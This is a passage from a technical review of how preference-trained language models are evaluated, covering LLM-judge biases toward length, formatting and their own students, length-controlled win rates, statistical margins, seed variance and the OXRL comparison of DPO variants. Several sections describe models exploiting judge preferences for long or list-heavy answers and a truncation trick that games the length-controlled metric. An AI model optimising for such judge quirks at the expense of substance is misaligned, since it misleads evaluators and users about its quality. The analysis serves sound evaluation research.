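The argument rules out some popular substitutes for the win rate. Accuracy at ranking the answers in a fixed dataset breaks the weighting rule, because the model might almost never write those answers. The DPO loss on held-out pairs breaks it for the same reason. Zhang and Ranganath show that this loss can improve while the win rate falls, so a loss curve like the one Kruzhilov tracked can't replace a win rate.

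The result doesn't specify h, though, and the choice of h can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A wins 60% of the time on every prompt, while model B wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 15% on the rest. By ordinary win rate, A leads, 60% to 57%. If h is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), B leads, 1.43 to 0.41. Log-odds is a reasonable choice because it amounts to comparing average rewards when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. When they don't, the choice of opponent can also reverse a ranking.

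A bigger limitation is that the argument takes the preferences as given. If they come from a judge that favours long answers, the win rate will measure success by that judge's standards. Zhang and Ranganath avoided the problem in their experiments by using one model both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results, which made the judge right by definition. No judge can be made right by definition when the aim is to find out what people want. The argument also doesn't count against measuring factual accuracy separately, because that information comes from outside the preference data.

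### How far LLM judges agree with people

*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's makers checked its judge against 20,000 human annotations. Papers more often quote AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For 38 models in both rankings, Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with raw AlpacaEval win rates and 0.98 with length-controlled ones. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, and 1 means the order is identical.

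Agreement on single pairs is much lower, at about 60% in Cui and colleagues' sample. In that sample and in Rafailov and colleagues' check on TL;DR, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can often disagree with people on single pairs and still agree with them about which model is better, because its random mistakes affect both models equally over hundreds of prompts. These mistakes shrink the measured difference but don't change which model leads.

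A judge with a near-perfect rank correlation may still be unreliable for comparing training methods. Win rates on AlpacaEval's leaderboard ranged from 2% to 50%, so even a crude judge could rank most of those models correctly, whereas two DPO variants trained from the same model may differ by only three points. The judge's errors also don't cancel out when they depend on a habit that only one of the models has, and preference training readily changes such habits.

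### Length

Length is the clearest example. Dubois and colleagues added a sentence to the AlpacaEval prompts asking several models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Against its own normal answers, which serve as the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 judged models with 13 billion parameters. The models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers.

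Longer answers can contain more useful information, and people like them too. AlpacaEval's designers did not control for length at first because human raters had shown a similar bias towards longer answers. But once developers began aiming for high leaderboard scores, models exploited the bias to a degree that Dubois and colleagues thought human raters would probably not have rewarded.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

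The correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt. For a model m, the baseline b and a prompt x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is

σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, represents the overall difference in strength.

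In the length term, d is how many characters longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Tanh squeezes d/s into the range from −1 to 1, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ, estimated separately for each model, sets how strongly length affects the verdict.

The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. In this term, γ_x describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b describes how much the model's chances of winning vary with that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once from all the models on the leaderboard and keep it fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

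The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions made without the length term. The following example uses invented numbers for three prompts, with a model term of −0.4, φ = 1, s = 600 characters and ψ_m − ψ_b = 0.5.

| Prompt | Extra characters | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted chance of winning | Without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +600 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 61% | 43% |
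| 2 | −300 | −0.46 | −0.30 | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | +1,800 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75% | 52% |
| Average | | | | 53% | 43% |

On the first prompt, the terms add up to −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.46, and σ(0.46) is about 61%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3, which gives 43%. The second answer was shorter than the baseline's, so removing the length term raises its chance of winning. Overall, a model that seemed slightly better than the baseline turns out to be worse once the length term is removed.

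On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the rankings of preference-trained models. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up twenty places.

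Length control only partly corrects for length. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still rose from 18.2% to 30.3% when the prompt asked for detail instead of brevity, and a 12-point change is larger than most differences between DPO variants. Some of that rise may reflect better answers, since a very terse answer can leave things out. The regression cannot show whether it does, because it estimates how the judge would have rated answers of equal length without anyone writing or reading such answers.

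A simple trick can also partly game the length-controlled measure. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Without a safeguard, the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small reduced the win rate to 12.2%. The measure can also be misleading in ordinary use. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that his group's PPO models scored highly on it and were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

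### How much of the gain from training is length

Singhal and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after PPO. They sorted its answers by length into 20-token groups and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward rose by 0.82, but the reward for answers of similar length rose by only 0.02, or 2% of the total gain. That 2% is unreliable because the lengths of the two models' answers barely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. With standard PPO, it was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

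They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. PPO with this rule beat the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. PPO with the trained reward models beat it 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. The judges were a panel of OpenAI models set up to imitate human preferences. Using a reward model trained on thousands of preferences instead of the length rule seemed to make almost no difference that this panel could detect.

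One control suggests that the panel did not judge by length alone. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT at 141 tokens, while length-only PPO won 56% at 118 tokens. Training for length under a KL penalty evidently changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged padding and led the model to write more descriptive text.

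The evidence on DPO is less discouraging. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR, where the chosen answers are only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH, and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR), but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. They then added a term to the loss that gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. This cut the length substantially without a statistically significant change in win rate on either dataset, even though GPT-4 was the judge, so much of the added length had apparently not raised the win rate.

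Park and colleagues also compared models whose answers had the same average length. Models trained with the extra term and a small β beat the dataset's chosen answers more often than ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. Length can't explain that difference, but the models with the smaller β had moved further from the reference model, and some of that movement improved the answers in ways that showed in GPT-4's judgements.

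### Format and answer order

Zhang and colleagues measured format bias by taking answers with a feature such as bold text, removing only that feature, and asking a judge to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would pick each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, with links in 87.25%, with emojis in 86.75% and with lists in 75.75%. Each figure comes from 200 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently, but it is still the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2.

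Human voters share some of these preferences, but more weakly. On Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of the others contained bold text. In AlpacaEval's records of GPT-4's choices, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%. GPT-4 also favoured answers with emojis and links, but Zhang and colleagues found no such preference among people.

A reward model can learn the same preference from very little data. The researchers removed every answer with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. Given the same answer with and without a list, it preferred the one with a list 51% of the time, which is almost neutral. They then added pairs in which the only difference was that the chosen answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs with bold text raised the preference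 for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Even 0.14%, about one pair in 700, raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

A judge's preference for lists can affect how methods rank, because methods differ in how strongly they exploit what the reward model or the labels favour. Since adding a list is easier than improving an argument, a method that optimises more aggressively may win on AlpacaEval by producing more lists.

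Answer order is easier to deal with. Suppose a judge that sees two equally good answers picks the first one 60% of the time. A model whose answers always came first would seem to beat an equally good model by 60% to 40%. AlpacaEval puts the answers in random order, and Arena-Hard has the judge compare every pair twice with the places swapped. Either precaution brings the expected result back to 50%. Neither makes the judge better at detecting differences in quality, and if its verdict changes with the order, the pair is in effect a tie.

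### Judges and the models related to them

Language models tend to favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same set of answers. Mistral Large won 32.7% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge. But Mistral Large gave high win rates in general, including 47.5% for Claude 3 Opus, more than it gave itself. All three judges put the models in the same order, so self-preference was smaller than the differences in quality between these models, which were large.

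A judge can also favour other models that were trained on its writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare these "students". They call a judge's inflated scores for its own students preference leakage, and expect it wherever the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model or from the same family, or where one descends from the other.

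Their leakage score measures how far a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings of that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this percentage with the equivalent one for Gemini's student. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 37.1% on Arena-Hard and 18.6% on AlpacaEval 2. If both averages were 50%, a score of 37.1% would mean that each judge gave its own student about 69% and the other judge gave it about 31%, so changing the judge would reverse the result. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage was close to zero, from −1.5% to 2.3%, so leakage depends heavily on which two models are involved.

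The usual recipe of training on UltraFeedback and testing on AlpacaEval 2 looks vulnerable to leakage, because GPT-4 models both label the training data and judge the results. But the students in the main experiment learned by imitating whole answers, which carry much more of a model's style than labels do, so leakage may be weaker here. If all the methods in a comparison use the same pairs, leakage may also raise their scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking intact. It would distort the ranking if one method fitted its model to the labeller's taste more closely than another did, and an AlpacaEval score alone can't distinguish that from better answers.

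### Do judges notice errors?

A judge that rewards style could still be useful if stylish answers were also accurate and safe. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction-following and safety. All of its questions have known correct answers.

The researchers first asked LLM judges to rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness, averaged over four judges. Good models tend to write well and get more facts right, so this doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. A second experiment is more convincing. When the researchers changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, for instance turning "always" into "never", the model's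 Arena-Hard score fell by 13%. When they had the answers rewritten in a sarcastic tone with the facts left alone, the score fell by 96%. To save money, they used a small judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one might catch more of the errors. Even answers with no content have scored highly with LLM judges.

Feuer and colleagues also measured how DPO on UltraFeedback changed the scores of three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained with SFT on different data. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO.

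| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose and world knowledge fell every time, while the changes in instruction-following were within the margin of error. After DPO, the Tulu model was ahead of the Magpie model on all three tests with known answers, but Arena-Hard ranked them in the opposite order, with the Tulu model scoring less than a third as high as the Magpie model.

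The paper's evidence does not fully support its broader claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with such measures. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. World knowledge is also a narrow proxy for honesty, because a model can do worse on a quiz without making more false statements in conversation. The table supports a more limited conclusion, that a large gain in win rate can coincide with a small loss of knowledge that the judge's preferences do not reveal.

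### What the usual precautions leave unsolved

Swapping the order of the answers removes the average advantage of coming first but does nothing about length, format or factual errors. Averaging the verdicts of judges from different companies should reduce self-preference and leakage, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. In Feuer and colleagues' panel of three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, style predicted the overall score almost perfectly for every judge.

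Giving the judge explicit criteria may help somewhat. UltraFeedback, which scores four qualities separately, shows weaker format biases than datasets built on a single overall preference, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate scores are the reason. But when Feuer and colleagues gave their judges a list of criteria, the overall verdict still followed style.

Human checks can expose preferences that people don't share with the judge model, such as GPT-4's preference for emojis. They are slow and expensive, so researchers usually run them on small samples, and people have their own bias towards long, well-formatted answers. HH's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's volunteers also have little reason to check facts. Tests with known answers catch a loss of knowledge that human raters and LLM judges both miss, but no such test exists for whether a summary captures the point of a Reddit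 post, so someone has to read the post and compare summaries of similar length.

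## How large must a difference be before it counts?

Two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same win rate, even if the judge isn't biased toward length or lists. Chance affects the comparison in three ways. The test uses one of many possible sets of prompts, the judge gets some verdicts wrong, and each model usually comes from a single training run, whose result depends on the random seed. Adding prompts reduces the first source of error and part of the second, but it can't correct for a lucky training run.

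### Chance in the choice of prompts

Suppose the test prompts are a random sample of all prompts of that kind. If a model wins on a share p of n prompts, the typical error from having used this sample and not another is the standard error:

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate will include the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For win rates near 50%, the margins in percentage points are:

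| Prompts | Standard error | 95% margin for one win rate | 95% margin for the difference between two win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |

The margins in the last column are wider because both win rates contain error. The standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is about 1.4 times the standard error of either one when the two are similar.

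In Yuan and colleagues' tests of the base Llama-3-8B, CPO led DPO by 2.7 points on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Both win rates were below 25%, where the margin of error on the difference is 4.1 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, DPO led CPO by 10.8 points, which is more than four standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't plausibly explain the difference.

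The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Test prompts taken from successive turns of one HH conversation would be related in a similar way, and treating each conversation as a single unit corrects for this. Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that holds here, a reported margin of ±3.5 points should be between ±5.8 and ±8.8.

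### Why it helps to use the same prompts

The margins for differences in the table apply when two models answer separate sets of prompts. Usually they answer the same prompts, some of which are easy for both. An unusually easy set then raises both win rates but barely changes the difference between them. A paired analysis uses this by calculating the difference on each prompt first.

In this invented example, methods A and B each face the same opponent on 500 prompts:

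| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 190 | 76 |
| A loses | 49 | 185 |

On 500 prompts, A wins 266 times (53.2%) and B 239 times (47.8%), a difference of 5.4 points. Treating the two rates as separate samples gives a margin of ±6.2 points on their difference, so the result is inconclusive. But A and B had the same outcome on 375 prompts, which give no evidence about which is better. Scoring each prompt as +1 if only A wins, −1 if only B wins and 0 if the outcomes match gives a variance of 125/500 − 0.054² = 0.247 and a standard error of 2.2 points. The margin is then ±4.4 points, smaller than the difference, so the same data favour A.

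The gain depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate across prompts. The correlation in the example is about 0.5, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found to be typical across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Its rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. The paper's data come largely from tests with right and wrong answers, so the correlation may differ for judged win rates. The rule would cut the margin of error on CPO's AlpacaEval 2 lead from 4.1 points to about 2.9, still slightly more than the lead of 2.7.

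When two methods are compared directly, the win rate is already a paired result. HyPO beat DPO on 55.9% of the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, a win rate 3.4 standard errors above 50%.

A real difference can also go undetected. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 805 prompts and the usual correlation, that is 4.9 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,200 prompts, and a 2-point difference about 4,900. Most differences between DPO variants on AlpacaEval 2 are therefore too small to detect reliably.

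Sampling several answers to each prompt can make smaller differences detectable, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions. With an LLM judge, though, each extra answer also requires an extra verdict.

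### What judge errors do to a win rate

Suppose a judge identifies the better answer with probability q, whichever model wrote it. If the true win rate is w, the measured rate is

q·w + (1 − q)(1 − w)

If a judge is right with probability q, it turns a true win rate of w into an expected measured win rate of qw + (1 − q)(1 − w). A judge that is right 70% of the time therefore turns a true win rate of 60% into 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, or 54%. Its errors multiply the distance from 50% by 2q − 1, here 0.4, so a lead of 10 points over 50% shrinks to 4. On 200 prompts the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the 4-point lead is barely more than one standard error.

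| Judge's accuracy | Measured rate when the true rate is 60% | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | about 200 |
| 80% | 56% | about 550 |
| 70% | 54% | about 1,230 |
| 60% | 52% | about 4,900 |

With 200 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference is 80% with a perfect judge and about 20% with the 70% judge. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) used 200 prompts and the 70% judge for TL;DR and HH.

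If q is known, inverting the formula turns the measured 54% back into 60%. This removes the average distortion, but dividing by 0.4 also raises the standard error from 3.5 to 8.8 points. The value of q is also an estimate. If the judge's accuracy is 70% on 100 human-labelled pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points. An accuracy of 79% would imply a true win rate of 57%, while an accuracy of 61% would imply a true win rate of 68%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends intervals that cover the uncertainty in both the test data and the human-labelled calibration data.

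Errors that favour one model are more dangerous. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers. The judge is right 80% of the time when A's answer is better but only 60% of the time when B's is. A's measured win rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. More prompts would only make this false result look more certain. Correcting it requires the judge's accuracy in each of the two cases, not just its overall accuracy of 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one calibration suits every model, and that even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. This matters for comparisons of DPO variants, which are often nearly tied.

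### Chance in the training run

A margin of error calculated across prompts applies only to the particular models that were trained. Showing that one method would also do better when someone else uses it requires training several models with each method.

Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered this problem before language models were common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes training the same algorithm on a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, and averaging the runs in two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups, with a p-value of 0.0016, which means that a difference at least that large would have a probability of 0.16% if there were no real difference. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer got p = 0.031 when they compared two algorithms with the same true performance,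 using five seeds for each. With a 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons of equal algorithms will give a false positive, so a convincing result can be wrong even when the test is working correctly.

If scores across seeds have standard deviation s, detecting a difference Δ with 80% power takes about 15.7 × (s/Δ)² runs of each method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points in reinforcement-learning runs. At that level, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. If the standard deviation were 2 points, 16 runs per method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain.

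The seed variance also limits the value of a larger test. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points and the paired standard error on 805 prompts is 1.8:

| Prompts | Runs per method | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1 | ±6.5 |
| 8,050 | 1 | ±5.7 |
| 805 | 5 | ±4.3 |

Training each method five times helps more than using ten times as many prompts. With only one run per method, a reader also can't estimate the seed variance, and so can't work out the first margin from the published result.

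Results on assistant data can vary extremely between seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small models trained with online DPO on HH and UltraFeedback prompts and checked on seven standard tests of general ability. For Gemma-2B trained on the harmlessness data with randomly chosen pairs, average accuracy changed by −9.55 points with a standard deviation of 15.90. Three runs with changes of 0, 0 and −28 points would give similar figures, and the paper attributes the spread to the collapse of individual seeds. Neither the average nor a single run would describe such a method well. Choosing the pairs by the model's uncertainty instead of at random avoided these collapses, but made far less difference with two stronger base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

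Extra seeds can also reverse a comparison. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One method kept solutions that matched the correct answer, and the other kept those that agreed with a majority vote of the model's answers. On the first seed, majority voting lost fewer problems for each one gained, 0.55 against 0.70. On the next two seeds it lost more, 1.53 against 0.74 and 1.33 against 0.45.

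The same researchers recommend at least three seeds. Three are enough to show that a method is erratic, but not to prove that two methods differ. If two methods were identical, all three runs of one would still beat all three runs of the other by chance one time in ten. With five runs each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

They also put the untrained model through the whole evaluation as if it had been trained. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, it appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of 200 problems and gain the ability to solve six others. Most of these changes came from how the server batched requests, which slightly alters a model's output. A similar check for win rates could compare two sets of answers from the SFT model. The win rate should be close to 50%, and repeating the check would show how much it varies by chance.

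### Many comparisons at once

Testing 19 alternatives to DPO at the 5% level produces about one false alarm on average, even if all of them are exactly as good as DPO. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, in this case lowering it to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real differences much harder to establish.

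A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/19 times the chosen rate, and declares the first k results significant. This approach is better suited to searching for promising methods, where a few mistakes are tolerable, than to claiming that one particular method wins.

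Neither correction works if the paper leaves out some of the comparisons. Trying several checkpoints or test sets and publishing the best result is also multiple testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* notes that some papers of its time reported only the best of several runs. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, the best of five runs will on average score 2.3 points above the method's true mean.

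### The OXRL study

Li's 2026 study is one of the few to compare many methods using repeated runs and a correction for multiple tests. Li wrote a codebase called OXRL in which 51 training algorithms share the same data handling, optimiser and evaluation. The main experiment covers eight algorithms and four sizes of the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not every algorithm was run at every size. Li trained the models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, with preference pairs made from a model's own attempts, and tested them on 1,319 further problems.

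| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

IPO, KTO and SimPO are DPO variants, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO. Two other versions of GRPO did worse, and one of them failed almost completely. The four methods tested at both 3 and 7 billion parameters rank in exactly the opposite order at the two sizes.

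Much of this reversal depends on how the models formatted their answers. The strict rule, used for the main scores, counts an answer only if it has the required format, while the lenient rule also accepts a number presented another way. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. At 7 billion, lenient scoring moves SimPO from first place to fourth of five and puts DPO first. Among the five methods tested at both sizes, SFT still drops from first at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion. The ranking therefore does change with size, but SimPO's rise from worst to best depends on formatting.

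SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is also small. The margin of error at these scores is ±2.7 points for two separate samples of 1,319 problems. The lead might be just barely significant in a paired analysis, but neither analysis accounts for variation between training runs.

### Seeds that had almost no effect

After most of the experiments, Li discovered that changing the seed had almost no effect on the offline methods. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order in which training examples reach the model. It uses seed 0 unless the programmer passes it another, and OXRL did not. So repeated runs gave identical scores, such as 51.18% three times for DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. The exception was one run of IPO at 0.5 billion parameters, which differed from the others by about half a point. A reader could have mistaken the identical scores for perfect stability, and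 other studies that use DistributedSampler may contain the same error.

Li repaired the code and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. Their order did not change, but DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. For both methods, the old score was higher than all three new ones. KTO beat IPO by a point with one seed and lost to it with the other two.

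The standard deviations also need care. The standard deviation of 2.01 points given for DPO at 3 billion parameters was calculated from scores of 16.45% and 12.43%, using a formula that divides by the number of runs. The usual formula for estimating variation from a sample divides by one less than that number and gives 2.84. Li did not repeat the runs at 7 billion parameters, so the 7-billion-parameter side of the reversal is effectively based on one training run per method.

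### Did no variant beat DPO?

In the second experiment, Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each method. Li compared every variant with DPO using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in average score by its standard error and allows the two methods' scores to have different spreads. No variant was significantly better than DPO after the Bonferroni correction. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

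ORPO came closest, with an average of 53.89% and a standard deviation of 0.60, against 49.76% and 2.27 for DPO. The standard error of the difference is √((0.60² + 2.27²)/5) = 1.05, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is 3.9 standard errors. With so few runs, that gives a p-value of 0.013, which is below the ordinary 5% threshold but above the corrected one of 0.0026. An interval at the corrected level runs from about −2 to +10 points, which is far too wide to show that ORPO offers no improvement.

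Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% leads to the same conclusion as the Bonferroni correction, but at 10%, ORPO and another variant, DPOP, both count as better than DPO.

With five runs per method, a two-sample t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is about 2.0 standard deviations at the 5% level, or about 3.4 at the corrected level. Given DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, that means 4.6 and 7.7 points. Li's statement that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, is therefore wrong by a wide margin. Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations with that power would take 26 seeds per method at the 5% level and nearly 50 at the corrected level. With five, the chance of detecting it is about 20% and 2% respectively. Even if ORPO's true advantage were as large as the measured one, the experiment would have had less than a 50%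 chance of confirming it.

The experiment therefore can't support the paper's claim that changing the loss function brings negligible returns. It gives reason to doubt that any variant at its default settings beats DPO by 8 points or more on this task, but it provides little evidence for or against gains of 2 or 3 points, which papers introducing new variants often report.

The paper's scores also conflict with its training losses. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, a sign of the sampler fault. Identical training should produce identical models, which should give identical answers here because they always picked the most probable token. Yet the scores of all 20 methods vary across seeds, with spreads from 0.60 to 5.13 points. Batching on the server could cause small differences, but probably not a standard deviation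 of 2 points on 1,319 problems. In the earlier runs with the same fault, the only difference was half a point, for IPO. The paper does not resolve the conflict. If the 12 methods had only one effective training run each, their five scores are not independent repetitions and the p-values have no clear meaning.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program checks the final number and no judge compares styles. The differences between methods did not carry over even to harder mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. A single MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the methods cannot be reliably ranked there, and Li's observation that the ranking changed again means little. Summarisation and chat differ even more from GSM8K,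 so the seed variance and the ranking of methods would have to be measured again on those tasks.

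## Does reinforcement learning with a reward model beat training directly on preferences?

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported that it matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue and was much simpler to use. In 2024, several groups responded that PPO does better than DPO when run properly, while others argued that PPO was needlessly complicated even for reinforcement learning. A large Google study in 2025 ranked DPO and some simple reinforcement-learning algorithms above PPO. Knowing how each algorithm uses a reward score helps to show whether these results contradict each other.

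### From a reward score to an update

The reinforcement-learning methods all begin in the same way. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty for that answer:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the whole answer as one decision. It changes the model's parameters by

η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

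where η is the learning rate and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The baseline b is a guess at the usual reward, such as the average over training so far. An answer that scores above the baseline becomes more probable, and one that scores below it becomes less probable. Without a baseline, a reward model that gave only positive scores would push up every answer the model happened to write. The better answers would still win in the long run, but the updates would be much noisier.

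PPO treats every token as a separate decision. Each token carries its own share of the KL penalty, and the last one also receives the reward model's score. A second network, the value model, predicts from a partly written answer how much reward is still to come. The difference between what followed a token and what the value model expected is the token's advantage, A. PPO also uses each batch of answers for several updates, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote them. To keep the updates from going too far, it maximises

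min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with an advantage of 1 has gone from a probability of 20% to 25%. Then ρ is 1.25, the expression is stuck at 1.2, and PPO has no reason to raise the token any further. If the advantage were −1, the expression would be −1.25 and the update would still push the token back down.

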